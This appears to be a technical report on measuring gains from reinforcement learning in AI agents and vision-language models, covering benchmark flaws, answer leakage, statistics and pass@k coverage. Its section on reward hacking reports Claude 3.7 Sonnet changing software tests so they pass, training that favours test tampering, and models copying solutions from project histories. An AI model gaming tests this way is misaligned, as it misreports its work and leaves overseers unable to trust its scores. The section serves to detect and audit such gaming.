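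The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, not far below the best model's score at release.

One Epoch AI author classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. They found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, where it types commands instead of clicking. On another 30%, it can replace much of the screen work with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one spreadsheet task is to fill every blank cell with the value of the cell above, which a short script can easily do once the agent has found the file.

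Almost half of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, require little use of the screen. Suppose RL raises an agent's success rate on those tasks from 50% to 72% and changes nothing on the rest. Its OSWorld score rises by about 10 points, although it is no better at using the screen. Reporting scores separately for each group of tasks would reveal this. Evaluators could also run the agent with a terminal and no screenshots, much as they run visual benchmarks without images.

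About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user asks for a car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the user didn't ask for. Errors can also help an agent. When the user complains that a spreadsheet is zoomed in too far, the script accepts any lower zoom level, even one too small to read.

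The test also changes over time. A major update in July 2025 revised most of the instructions and graders, and the maintainers had changed another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Roughly 10% of tasks use live websites, which can change or disappear. If the maintainers repair a broken task, a model tested later gets a higher score without being any better. Running both models on the same version in the same week avoids these problems in a before-and-after comparison.

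By August 2026, Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, with a limit of 100 steps, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors at the last count, so little room remains for measuring gains in the best models. OSWorld 2.0 has more room. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *OSWorld2.0*, while the median for the original was two minutes.

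### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents and is text-only. Each problem comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to write a change that resolves the issue. Hidden tests then check that the issue is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems taken from an earlier version.

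In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. For instance, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to additional problems that the agent had not been told about.

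About 82 of the 500 problems have those flaws. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it probably missed tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, because models pass those.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution, with exact line numbers, from little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a parameter memorized from a later version of the software. A higher score could therefore reflect better coding or more memorization, and memorization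 helps most on the flawed problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After OpenAI audited this benchmark, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracted the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit in which 15–24% of tasks were judged unsolvable as written.

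If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 75 or so of its successes must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, but reviewers named weak tests as the main problem on only 4–9% of the benchmark, which is slightly too few to explain all of these successes. On the others, the model either guessed the hidden requirements or already knew them.

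No single test has become the standard. Anthropic's launch comparison for Fable 5.2 includes two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specially for testing, which avoids both the mismatched tests and the published solutions. Such benchmarks cost more to build, and solutions can still leak once the tasks become public. Leaked answers in an old benchmark do less harm to a before-and-after comparison if the leak happened in pretraining, since both checkpoints then have the same advantage. But RL may make a model better at using what it remembers, so private problems are still safer.

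### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is much closer to paid work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects, which came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total. They include architectural drawings, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, and many require the agent to look at images and produce new ones. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

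| Best agent | Automation rate | What it ran with |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | The original scaffolds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Code with screen control, a critic and up to $150 per project |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | High effort setting |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The best agent went from 6 successful projects to about 99 in a little over a year. Chance alone cannot explain a change of that size, since the standard error at 41.3% is only about 3 points. But chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 (6.3%) and Opus 4.8 (8.3%), which is five projects.

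The models' share of the rise is harder to determine because the test setup also changed. For the mid-2026 results, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes new scaffolds, more professional software, a graphics processor when needed and a spending cap of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The evaluators also added a critic, a second agent that opens the finished files and compares them with the client's brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget is spent. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results. Running an old model such as Opus 4.6 in the new setup would show how much of the jump from 4.17% to 15.8% came from the setup.

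The number of projects behind a score can also vary. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators presumably finished the rest.

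Human grading is slow and expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge so that its average for four older models matched the human result of 3.3%, then used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90) but greatly exaggerated the improvement. This matters for measuring RL gains because evaluators often calibrate a judge on an old model and then use it on a new one, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are not very good at operating 3D software.

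On this index, the time a person needs to complete a project does not predict whether a model will fail at it, so the time horizon (the length of task a model can usually complete) describes these results poorly.

Performance on real work can also look very different depending on the standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A follow-up with six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

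### One agent before and after RL

All of the improvements so far are between releases. The clearest case of a gain within a single model is a small one. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, in four simple visual environments. The model crosses a grid while avoiding holes in FrozenLake, builds a sum equal to 12 from number cards in EzPoints, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and finds objects in simulated 3D rooms in Navigation.

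Training lasted 150 steps. In each step the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 starting positions, so a full run used 19,200 rollouts.

| Environment | Success before RL | Success after RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EzPoints | 1.56% | 81.25% | 79.7 |
| FrozenLake | 15.62% | 78.13% | 62.5 |
| Sokoban | 13.47% | 80.35% | 66.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report a similarly large gain in Navigation. The EzPoints and FrozenLake results are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests they tested on about 64 episodes. With that many episodes, a score of 80% has a standard error of 5 points, so the gains are far too large to be luck.

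The EzPoints result also suggests that RL can start learning from very few successes. At a success rate of 1.56%, about 2 of the 128 rollouts in the first step would have succeeded. The low starting score may partly reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the rules or with the format the environment requires for moves. If so, a few examples in the prompt would have raised the starting score, and the gain from RL would have been smaller.

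The researchers tested the agent in the same environments it trained in. The results show that RL can teach a small vision-language model a particular visual game in 150 steps, but not that the model became a better agent elsewhere. On separate questions about what was in the scenes, accuracy rose by up to about 11 points, a much smaller gain than in the games.

For people who use computer agents, gains on applications that played no part in training matter more than gains on the ones that did. An evaluator could train an agent on tasks in a spreadsheet and a web browser, for example, then run the starting checkpoint and the finished model on tasks in an image editor, with the same scaffold and step limit. Some transfer seems likely. Epoch AI cites earlier work in which adding training data from a second operating system improved an agent's performance on the first. In the same work, however,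 agents trained on only one system did worse on the other than agents trained directly on that other system. A large gain on applications used in training therefore probably overestimates the gain on new ones.

### Scoring without doing the task

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole in the environment or the grader. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a robot arm that researchers rewarded for raising the bottom face of a red block high above the table. They intended the arm to stack the block on a blue one, but it turned the red block upside down instead. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed software tests so that they passed, without fixing the software.

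RL encourages agents to exploit loopholes in the scoring because the update depends only on the score. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard coding task. In seven it works honestly and fails, and in one it tampers with the tests and passes. Under the GRPO formula, the tampering gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. Honest attempts succeed less often on harder tasks, so the update favours the loophole more strongly. The problem is worse when a task is broken and its tests reject every correct solution, because training then rewards only attempts that get around the tests.

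The training reward rises whether or not the agent cheats, and a benchmark score may too if its grader has the same weakness. The most direct check is to read transcripts of what the agent did, examining the successes as closely as the failures. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Tasks that can't be solved honestly are also useful, since any success on them needs an explanation.

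Evaluators can check the grader separately by giving it work of known quality. The grader should reject an untouched file and a half-finished repair, and accept a correct solution that looks nothing like the stored one. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task. The researcher confirmed 200 tasks as broken and the engineers 249, so even careful auditors disagree about whether a task is broken or just hard.

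To measure a gain, reviewers have to audit the model both before and after RL. Suppose an agent's score rises from 40% to 60%, and reviewers find that 1 point of the first score and 9 points of the second came from loopholes. The agent then solved 39% of tasks without loopholes before training and 51% after it, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. Auditing only the finished model would give a gain of 11 points, which is close here but would be badly wrong if the starting checkpoint also used loopholes often. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic reduced reward hacking in its Claude 4 models by improving the training environments, making the reward clearer and monitoring for hacking. A developer who does this may see a smaller rise in the benchmark score from RL even though the agent has learned more.

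## Comparing a model before and after training

The gain from RL is the model's score after training minus its score before, so an error in either score changes the measured gain. In 2025, researchers re-examined many published gains, mostly in text-only mathematics, and found that some shrank or disappeared once the starting model was tested fairly. Others could have been due to chance, because popular tests such as AIME have only 30 questions. To rule out both problems, an evaluator needs a careful test of the starting model, a few control runs and some simple statistics.

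### Testing both models fairly

A fair comparison needs the same questions, prompt format, token limit, sampling settings and answer extraction (the code that finds the final answer in a response). In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices matter, using nine text-only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems varied by up to 15 points with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and by up to 8 points with top-p, which rules out unlikely tokens. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

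Published results often differ in their length limits and in the number of answers they use per question. Among the results that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, the limits range from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens and the number of answers from 1 to 64. A low limit cuts off long answers before they reach a result, which can lower one checkpoint's score much more than the other's.

Identical settings can also be unfair. Developers train chat models with a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A pretrained model without chat training may do much worse with this template, and if the evaluator uses it for both models, part of the gain is just from learning the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore tune the temperature and top-p separately for each model. It is probably best to report two comparisons, one with identical settings and one with each model's best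 settings, chosen on questions outside the test. The second comparison shows what RL added beyond what a better prompt could do.

The evaluator should also check the starting score against the best published score for the same model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven widely read papers on RL. In most of them, the starting score was well below the model's official score or its score in a standardized test. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison inexact. But adding examples requires no training, so a model trained with RL should at least beat the score they produce.

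Extra training runs help to interpret whatever gain remains. The evaluator can train an SFT control on the same data and repeat the RL run with different random seeds. The repeated runs show whether the recipe works reliably, which testing one finished model many times cannot show. Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, recommend averaging three runs as a compromise between reliability and cost. However, if the three scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average score is still about ±5 points.

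*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another easy check, which is to compare two sets of answers from the same model. If the comparison shows a clear gain, something is usually wrong with the test.

### How large a gain could be luck

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

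At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, a score's standard error is 9.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 12.9 points. A gain on one year's AIME, which has 30 questions, would have to be about 26 points to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

Evaluators often try to fix this by sampling many answers per question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this helps only up to a point. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of the score is

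$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between its answers to that question. More answers shrink only the second term. The first term reflects which questions happened to be on the test, and only more questions can reduce it. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. This gives the following standard errors:

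| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 5.4 |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.3 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 |

A common mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 30 questions as answers to 300 different questions, which halves the apparent error. Treating related questions as independent also understates the error. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that the standard error was 1.62 points when he grouped the translations of each problem and 0.86 when he didn't. SeePhys Pro, which presents each physics problem in four forms, needs the same correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

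Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this either. The model then gives the same answer every time, but it always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 40% of the time. In the example above, this triples $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ and brings the standard error on 30 questions back to 9.1 points.

Pairing is much more effective. Because both checkpoints answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question, and the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. If the checkpoints disagree on a share $d$ of the questions and the gain is $g$, then

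$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only one of the two models is right on 10% of questions and the gain is 3 points, so training corrects the answers to 6.5% of the questions and introduces errors on 3.5%. The gain reaches two standard errors when $n$, the number of questions, is 0.0991/0.015², or about 440. Without pairing, at around 50% accuracy, it would take about 2,200. With 440 questions and a true gain of 3 points, the measured gain will still fall below two standard errors about half of the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain needs about 860 questions.

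A disagreement of 10% is also optimistic when the model samples its answers at random. In Miller's example, two runs of the same model would disagree on a third of the questions, and detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,480 questions. Averaging over repeated samples removes the disagreement that comes from randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons this randomness usually adds more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference that a typical comparison could detect fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to 2–4 with pairing and averaging. When two training runs from the same checkpoint were compared on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from randomness.

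A sensible design for a before-and-after test is to sample several answers to each of a few hundred questions. With only 30 questions, even with several answers to each, the result could change a lot with a different set of questions, because RL may have helped a lot on a few of them and not at all on the rest.

### Published gains under a standard test

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published text-only models in one standard setup, with ten runs on each AIME and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some of the models were built on a small model that DeepSeek had already trained by SFT on R1's solutions, and others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained math model.

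| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15%, but these did not appear in the re-test. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly raised scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 but added nothing on AIME 2025.

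The paper judges the gains on AIME 2024 a little too harshly. It argues that they fall within the spread of the starting model's scores, but that spread is for single runs, while the gains are differences between ten-run averages. The starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points across single runs, which falls to 1.5 for the average of ten. By this measure, FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points is too large to come from random sampling alone, although it still depends on only 30 questions.

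Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalizes better than RL. But the SFT models they tested had learned from the written reasoning of larger models, so they had a stronger teacher as well as a different training method. This result makes SFT a good practical choice, but it doesn't show that SFT would generalize better than RL if both used the same data.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. After 300 steps, MATH-500 accuracy had risen by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when only certain wrong answers earned a reward, and 21.4 points when a coin toss decided the reward. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

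The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models barely improved with random rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and the correct rewards did clearly better.

Much of the gain came from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt, and their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Putting the numbers side by side gives a different picture of what RL added:

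| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, official prompt | 49.4 |
| Untrained, standard re-test | 64.3 |
| Untrained, irrelevant prompt | about 69 |
| After RL with random rewards | 70.8 |
| After RL with correct rewards | 78.5 |

Training with random rewards beat the irrelevant prompt by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be luck on 500 questions. Training with correct rewards beat that prompt by about 10 points and the standard re-test by 14. So RL with correct rewards still helped, but by less than half of the 29 points in the headline.

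Shao and colleagues first suggested that RL was bringing out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without, and the share with code rose from 65% to about 90% during training. This increase can explain only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, it would have added about 8 points, and even using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, well short of the 70.8% reached after training.

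### Leaked test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. A model that has never seen a question can rarely reproduce the rest of it word for word.

| Given 60% of the question | Exact completion (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
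| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench (newer questions) | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This is strong evidence of leakage. The comparison with another model matters because some questions have predictable endings. Even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions exactly when given the first 80% of each question's text.

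The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its results. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, not Qwen's skill at mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. The leakage is well established, but the experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because novelty isn't the only difference between the new problems and MATH-500. The new problems test long calculations, and the researchers used them for training as well as testing. Fresh competition problems similar to those in MATH-500 would be a cleaner test. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the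 apparent gain only brought Qwen up to the score it already got without a chat template.

The paper proposes a mechanism for the rest, based on GRPO's clipping. Random rewards raise and lower a token's probability equally often, while clipping pulls it back when it moves more than 20% from its old value. If a token starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the pulls balance. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit has an effect and the probability rises on average. Training with random rewards would then make the model more likely to write whatever it already tended to write, including memorized answers.

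### Replies and later work

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* also attributes the effect to clipping, but argues that clipping can strengthen any common habit from pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied Qwen's internal layers and supports the memorization explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also noted that one 2025 study of spurious rewards left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, an omission that can shift the starting score substantially. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, reports that some researchers have since found gains on models outside the Qwen family and consider the clipping effect too small to matter. The review calls the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models.

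Clay and colleagues showed that the choice of training prompts matters too. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, its MATH score barely changed and its score on AMC, another competition, fell. In a version of OLMo 3, the same kind of narrow training cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32% but barely affected general knowledge. Random rewards seem to help only when the model is already good at the task and the training stays close to that task.

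Leaked training questions can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The prompts contained no question the model could have memorized, but the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts included a mathematics instruction.

A training run with random rewards is a useful control, whatever explains its effect. If it produces most of the improvement, most of the improvement did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Training with grey pictures is a similar control for images. Evaluators should also use questions written after the starting model's training data ends, test more than one model family, and run the truncated-question test. For a VLM, they could remove the image and cut the text short.

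Test questions can leak into the training data during RL as well as pretraining. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* notes that earlier methods for detecting leaks covered only pretraining and SFT. A leak during RL raises the finished model's score but not the starting model's.

### Typical gains for vision-language models

The best-controlled results for open VLMs are modest. Ma and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on visual mathematics, repeating every experiment three times. They froze the vision encoder and the connector and trained only the language model. One training set had 5,000 problems with most of the information in the text, and the test set for it was 100 problems from MathVerse. The other had 2,101 geometry problems that depend more on the diagram, with a test set of 601 similar problems. As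 a control for the text-heavy set, they also used SFT on textbook solutions to the same problems, with the same number of passes through the data.

| Training set and model | Start (%) | SFT, average (%) | RL, average (%) | RL, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-heavy, Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.0 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| Text-heavy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 15.0 | 31.8 | 38.3 |
| Geometry, Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.1 | not run | 31.1 | 34.1 |
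| Geometry, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.6 | not run | 42.0 | 45.0 |

These are single-attempt test scores at a temperature close to zero. "Average" is the mean over all passes through the data, which probably understates the final gain because it includes checkpoints from early in training. "Best" is the highest score from any pass, which overstates the final gain. If the scores of 30 checkpoints varied at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would be about 6 points above the average even if the model had stopped improving. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on a validation set and running only that checkpoint on the test set, once.

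Qwen2-VL's average gain of 8 points on geometry is too large to be due to chance. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL gained 1.4 points on the 601 geometry questions and 3.8 points on the 100 text-heavy ones. With that many questions, either gain could be due to chance.

RL clearly did better than SFT here, the opposite of what Hochlehnert and colleagues found. The SFT data probably explains the difference. The SFT run here used textbook solutions, which are not written in the model's own style, while the SFT models in their study learned from detailed reasoning by stronger models. SFT here also made 30 passes over the same 5,000 solutions, which makes overfitting more likely. A fairer control would tune the SFT run as carefully as the RL run.

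Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-G1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 40,000 examples covering charts, mathematics, science, medicine and sets of several images. The results show how much the gain depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Start (%) | After RL (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuirBench (several images) | 39.8 | 61.5 | +21.7 |
| MathVista | 65.0 | 76.1 | +11.1 |
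| MathVision | 25.1 | 31.3 | +6.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.3 | 41.2 | +2.9 |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| VQA-RAD (medical images) | 74.5 | 72.1 | −2.4 |
| MMMU | 58.6 | 53.4 | −5.2 |
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | 73.5 | 65.5 | −8.0 |

The median change across all 18 scores in the paper was +2.7 points, and four scores fell. A developer who reported only the MathVista results would give a very different impression.

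These numbers are less reliable than those from Ma and colleagues, because most of the comparison scores come from other papers rather than tests under the same conditions. The gain on MuirBench looks especially doubtful. When Zha and colleagues trained the model without the specialized datasets, including the one with several images per question, it still scored 58.5%. Either the skill transferred remarkably well from other tasks or the starting score of 39.8% was too low. They also filtered the training data by its estimated effect on "target tasks". If those tasks included the benchmarks, the benchmarks were not fully held out.

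Neither group tested whether visual RL changed the model's performance on text. The main evidence is still the Kimi Team's small gains on three text benchmarks. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 questions, so its 1.7-point rise is more than three standard errors even without pairing results by question. The improvement is probably real, but its cause is uncertain without a control run trained on text alone. Visual tasks may train general habits of reasoning, which would fit Mistral's finding that RL on text raised visual scores. For smaller open models, evaluators could start by running a few text benchmarks on the checkpoints from before and after visual RL.

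## Testing whether training widened what the model can solve

RL can raise a model's accuracy by teaching it to solve problems it could never solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by comparing coverage, which is pass@k for a large $k$. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the starting model's coverage limits how much it can gain. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether RL does only this, mostly using text-only experiments, but there are now a few results for VLMs too.

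### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k on one problem, the evaluator samples $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. The estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction, also written C(n, k), is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts. The top is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random are all wrong. Averaging the estimate over all problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

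For example, if 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%. Using the observed success rate directly, as 1 − (1 − 2/16)⁸, gives only 66%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this simpler calculation consistently underestimates pass@k. The formula above is unbiased, but it is noisy when $n$ equals $k$, because each problem then counts as either solved or unsolved, and one lucky attempt can decide which.

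Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has ten problems and the starting model solves each with probability 0.1. After RL, the model solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| 9 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 60.0 |

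The trained model is much better for getting a single answer, but anyone who can generate 64 answers and check them automatically is better off with the starting model.

A large $k$ also rewards guessing. On four-option questions, a model that picks at random is right 25% of the time in one attempt and 99% within 16. If training makes this model pick the same option on every attempt, its pass@16 falls to about 25%, even though its ability to solve the questions hasn't changed. Coverage tests therefore need open-ended questions, or checks that are hard to pass by luck, such as software tests.

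### The case that RL narrows coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that built MMMU, started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher when allowed few attempts per problem (small $k$), but the starting models caught up, often after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k$ = 128.

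For the visual test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and evaluated it on MathVista and MathVision, leaving out the multiple-choice questions. The curves crossed again. They then read the solutions to the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting and trained models each had at least one properly reasoned solution for 7 of 8 problems, so lucky guessing was not the main explanation.

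Coverage kept falling as training continued. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
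| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the loss came after step 150, when held-out accuracy had almost stopped improving. At 128 prompts per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times by the end, so some of the narrowing may be ordinary overfitting. Three of the five other RL algorithms compared with GRPO ended very slightly above the starting model's 69.1%, which suggests RL does not have to narrow coverage.

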